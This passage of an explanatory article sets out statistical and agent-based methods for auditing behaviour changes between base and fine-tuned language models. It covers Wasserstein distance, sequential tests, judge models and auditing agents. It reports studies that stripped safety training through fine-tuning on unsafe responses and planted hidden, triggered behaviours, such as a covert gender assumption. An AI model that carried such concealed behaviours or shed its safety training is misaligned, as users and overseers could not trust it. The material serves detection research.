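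Wasserstein distance on embeddings also takes a lot of computation and many responses. With n responses from each model, computing it means finding the pairing with the smallest total distance, and standard exact algorithms take on the order of n³ steps. The distance between two samples from the same model shrinks slowly as the samples grow. In ten dimensions, halving it can take about 1,000 times as many responses, and embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, although real text may vary in far fewer.

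Giving each response a single score avoids most of these problems. The researcher can then compute the distance between two samples of equal size by sorting both lists of scores and averaging the gaps between scores of the same rank. Sorting n scores takes only about n log n steps. To use this shortcut on high-dimensional data, Kornhardt and colleagues project the data onto many random lines and average the one-dimensional results.

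On an ordered scale of whole numbers, there is an equivalent formula, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for answers from 1 to 10:

W = Σₖ | F(score ≤ k) − B(score ≤ k) |, for k from 1 to 9

where F(score ≤ k) and B(score ≤ k) are the shares of the two sets of answers that are at most k.

Sampling error still makes identical models look different. If a base model's harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the Wasserstein distance between two samples of n responses from it will average about 0.089/√n, which is 0.009 for 100 responses and 0.003 for 1,000. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) found an average Wasserstein distance of 1.02 between true and hallucinated answers from small models, and 0.34 when the labels were shuffled at random.

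### A rare severe change and a common trivial one

Suppose a judge model scores each response for harm from 0 to 1, and every response from the base model scores 0.1. After one round of fine-tuning, 1% of responses score 0.9 and the rest are unchanged. After a different round, every response scores 0.11.

| Measure | 1% of responses rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | Every response rises from 0.10 to 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
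| Wasserstein distance | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| TV | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rise in the 99th percentile | 0 | 0.01 |
| Rise in the 99.5th percentile | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Responses scoring above 0.5 | 1% | 0% |

Wasserstein distance ranks the trivial change above the dangerous one. When all the scores move in the same direction, the distance equals the change in the average score, so it hides rare behaviour as any average does.

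TV does much worse here because it ignores how far the scores moved. It reaches its maximum of 1 only because the two models have no score values in common. If the base model's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, raising them all by 0.01 would give a TV of 0.05, still five times the value for the dangerous change.

The Wasserstein-2 distance, which Kornhardt and colleagues use, averages the squared distances and then takes the square root. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so the result is eight times higher for the dangerous change. The 99.5th percentile separates the two changes even more clearly, but the 99th doesn't show the dangerous one because exactly 99% of the scores are still 0.1. An auditor who doesn't know how rare the behaviour is should report several high percentiles.

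Another option is to weight each outcome by how bad it would be. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, multiply the probability of each kind of response by its weight and add up the results. If scores of 0.1, 0.11 and 0.9 have weights of 1, 1.1 and 1,000, a dangerous change that moves 1% of responses from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the total by about 10, while a trivial one that moves every response from 0.1 to 0.11 raises it by 0.1. Choosing the weights takes judgement, but so does using the harm scores directly, which counts 80 responses that each get 0.01 worse as much as one that goes from 0.1 to 0.9.

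Garcia-Lorite and Merino also group responses with the same meaning before computing TV and JS, so that "Sure" and "Certainly" count as one outcome. They grouped the responses by hand and warn that this adds uncertainty. If the grouping puts a correct dose and a dangerous one together under "gives a dose", TV and JS can't detect a switch between them.

### Few tests on base and fine-tuned models

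Most recent work that applies Wasserstein distance to language models doesn't compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compares models' survey answers with people's. It uses Wasserstein distance rather than KL or JS because moving probability from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than moving it to "strongly disagree". *Speak vs. Know* also compares models with people, and found that replacing TV with Wasserstein distance made overconfident models look better. This was because the answer to which these models gave nearly all their probability was usually next to the most common human answer.

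In 17 of 24 comparisons, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found a change in Wasserstein distance from human answers that sampling error alone was unlikely to explain. The researchers changed the prompts, not the models. Distance from human answers is also a poor measure of how far two models are from each other, because one could be too agreeable and the other too critical by the same amount.

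Richter and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the toxicity scores of a chat model and those of its fine-tuned versions. The distance rose along with the average toxicity score, as we would expect if most of the scores moved up. This is too little evidence to say whether Wasserstein distance can detect dangerous changes that a simple average would miss.

### Testing behaviour scores as they arrive

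Richter and colleagues point out that an estimated distance doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether the model has really changed. A permutation test does, but only for a sample size fixed in advance. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, illustrate why with a drug trial in which researchers find no effect in 100 participants and test again with 200. Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm, so researchers who keep testing until they find an effect may eventually get one.

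A sequential test allows the researcher to check after every response and stop at any time. Richter and colleagues' test was, to their knowledge, the first to apply this idea to changes in a language model's behaviour. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model hasn't changed:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give both models the same prompt and score their responses for the behaviour, such as toxicity.
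3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(base score) − φ(fine-tuned score)) / exp(ε).
4. Stop and report a change if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, continue with the next prompt.

Here ε is the tolerance and φ is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network outputs 0.2 for a harmless response and −0.2 for a toxic one. If only the fine-tuned model's response is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the base model's response is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same. When both models are equally likely to give a toxic response, gains and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth in a fair game ever reaches 20 times its starting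 value is at most 1 in 20. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the researcher checks.

If the base model is toxic 5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 25%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.061 per prompt, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 50 prompts.

The test subtracts the tolerance from the growth in wealth on each bet. Richter and colleagues measure the true change by the largest difference in average output that any allowed network could produce between the two models' scores. In this example, that difference is 0.08 if the network's outputs must stay between -0.2 and 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.07, this change is too large for the tester to accept, but the tolerance also exceeds the growth of 0.061 per prompt, so the wealth tends to shrink. The test can therefore miss changes slightly above the tolerance, however many prompts the tester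 uses. Richter and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only if the wealth keeps growing fast enough, so their guarantee doesn't cover cases like this one.

### Results on toxicity

To test the method with the tolerance set to zero, Richter and colleagues undid the safety training of three chat models by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe responses. They saved ten checkpoints of each model. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

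They also repeated a standard fixed-size test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, after every batch of responses. For two of the three models, it gave a false alarm in 8.3% of runs, compared with 4.2% and 0% for their own sequential test. Each percentage comes from 24 runs, so the tests differ by only one or two false alarms per model. The mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to prefer the sequential test.

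Toxicity scores also showed side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Among the models Richter and colleagues compared to set their tolerances, the most toxic was a Llama model trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the model trained to refuse less.

Rare behaviour is still hard to detect. A single prompt can't quite double the wealth, so the test needs at least five prompts on which only the fine-tuned model's response is toxic. If one response in 1,000 is toxic after fine-tuning and none were before, finding those five takes at least about 5,000 prompts on average, more than the 4,000 used in Richter and colleagues' longest toxicity tests.

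### Better bets and fewer human labels

Later work has made sequential tests more efficient. The tester bets on each new observation, and one common method chooses the amount that would have earned the most so far. Xu and colleagues point out that early bets relied on poor predictions, so past earnings understate how good the current predictor is. Their method leaves out each past observation in turn, rebuilds the predictor from the others and checks how well it predicts the missing one. They applied this to MMD tests and tests of independence. After they added a correction to stop early bets from being too large, the method produced more powerful tests on a variety of real and synthetic problems.

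Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, address the cost of human labels. Their method, SOLD, decides whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a chosen tolerance. A judge model first predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label one prompt at a time, and each label gives an estimate of the overall change in accuracy:

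estimate = μ + (Y − m)/r

Y is 1 if only the new version answers the prompt correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. m is the judge's prediction for that prompt, μ is its average prediction over all prompts, and r is how often the method picks that prompt compared with picking at random. A biased judge slows the test down but doesn't make it invalid, because the labels correct the bias.

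Zhou and colleagues show that skipping prompts on which the judge is nearly certain can backfire. Suppose the judge predicts an average gain of 0.03 and is 99% sure that only the new version gets a certain prompt right, so m is 0.985. If the method picks this prompt a fifth as often as random choice would, and the judge is completely wrong, the estimate is 0.03 − 1.985/0.2, or about −9.9. The tester has to keep every bet small enough to survive such a result, even if it never happens. SOLD avoids this by making each prompt's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two sets of real questions.

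The same method could in principle compare safe and harmful responses instead of right and wrong ones, but it would still test an average. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a change that made one response in 200 harmful would count as negligible.

### Letting a model describe the differences

For all these tests, someone has to choose a behaviour to score. Kempf and colleagues instead had a language model describe the differences between pairs of responses. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, with the source of each response hidden.

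They report two numbers for each hypothesis. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds more of the behaviour in one response than in the other, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the expected model shows more of it. Combining them into a single score can hide rare behaviour. If the models differ on only 10% of prompts, but the expected model always shows more of the behaviour on those, the combined score would be the same as if they differed on every prompt and the expected model showed more of it only 55% of the time.

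The hypothesis about dangerous advice mentioned earlier, from the model trained on risky financial advice, had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100%. With so few prompts, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%, but the direction of the change is still clear. Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was. This one scored 2.67 out of 5, below a hypothesis about factual errors at 3.33, so an auditor who read only the top-rated findings might have missed it.

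They also tried using KL to find behavioural differences. They fed one model's responses to both models and gave each position a score:

score = KL / (entropy of one model's next-token distribution + entropy of the other's)

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At the highest-scoring positions, each model continued the text 20 times, and a judge described the differences. Most were in formatting, such as whether a heading used hash signs or bold text.

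This is weaker evidence against KL than it seems. The published examples all compare two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the text-based methods also found mainly style and formatting differences between them. The score also gives more weight to disagreements where each model puts most of its probability on one token. If one model gives 99% probability to a hash sign and the other gives 99% to bold text, the score is about 40. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99% to 80%, the score computed with KL(fine-tuned‖base) is only about 0.8, because the fine-tuned model's probability is more spread out. Kempf and colleagues chose the formula to find active disagreement, but it would rank many partial losses of refusal far down the list.

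### Why the hidden gender assumption went unnoticed

Neither of the text-based methods used by Kempf and colleagues detected the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. The training had worked, because the model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 everyday prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses from both models to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the base model did so at least as often as the fine-tuned one. A larger check on 513 suitable prompts also found no clear difference.

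The judge was unreliable too. It labelled one packing guide as assuming a female user because it advised modest dress, "especially for women", but labelled another with nearly the same phrase as neutral. On English prompts, two judge models also disagreed about which model assumed a female user more often.

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. But according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), comparing two models' internal features can also turn up thousands of differences to check, of which only a few may matter.

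### Agents that write their own prompts

If everyday prompts don't bring out a behaviour, an AI agent can look for prompts that do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described one such agent in a post on the Alignment Forum. The agent had up to ten turns to question two models. It could request up to five responses from each model at a time, form a hypothesis and try to disprove it with new prompts. The team told it to assume the models were identical unless it found strong evidence otherwise.

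The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting from different prompts. In these runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when refusing to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them only if the user brought up self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. A fixed set of prompts could easily miss both differences.

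An agent that searches small samples for any pattern will sometimes find one by chance, so the team also tested it on two copies of the same model. It seldom reported a difference, and the team expect that having a separate agent check each finding would reduce false alarms further.

They then planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent worked out that short prompts triggered French and put the limit at about 175 to 180 characters. It was generally better at identifying what had changed than at identifying when the change appeared. For subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer, comparing two models nearly always worked better than examining the altered model alone.

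The agent missed the hidden gender assumption as well, even though it could have asked about wedding clothes. It did find that the fine-tuned Gemma model gave shorter answers and no longer pointed out that it was an AI when users needed medical help. The second change could matter for safety, and nobody had planted it.

An agent can search for unusual prompts, but five responses to each will usually miss an unlikely output. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, all five will be harmless 99.5% of the time. The agent also stops when it decides it has enough evidence, which makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers sequential tests for auditors who choose each prompt based on earlier results and can stop at any time.

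### Can we trust the judge and the score?

All these methods replace an exact calculation with the output of a model that can be wrong. Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores and found that their test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. This suggests that when the behaviour is common, random errors mostly increase the number of prompts needed. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a change in writing style can alter the judge's error rate and make a model look safer than it is.

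Even an accurate score misses behaviour it wasn't designed to measure. Richter and colleagues' zero-tolerance test can use several scores at once without increasing the false alarm rate, but someone still has to think of each score. A judge or an agent can write descriptions without a list of behaviours, but these depend on what it detects and on which prompts the models receive.

A full-vocabulary divergence avoids these problems because it includes changes nobody anticipated. But it doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so a person or a judge model eventually has to read the text. The two approaches work well together because a researcher can use token-level measures to choose which prompts and positions to examine, then sample responses there and judge what they mean.
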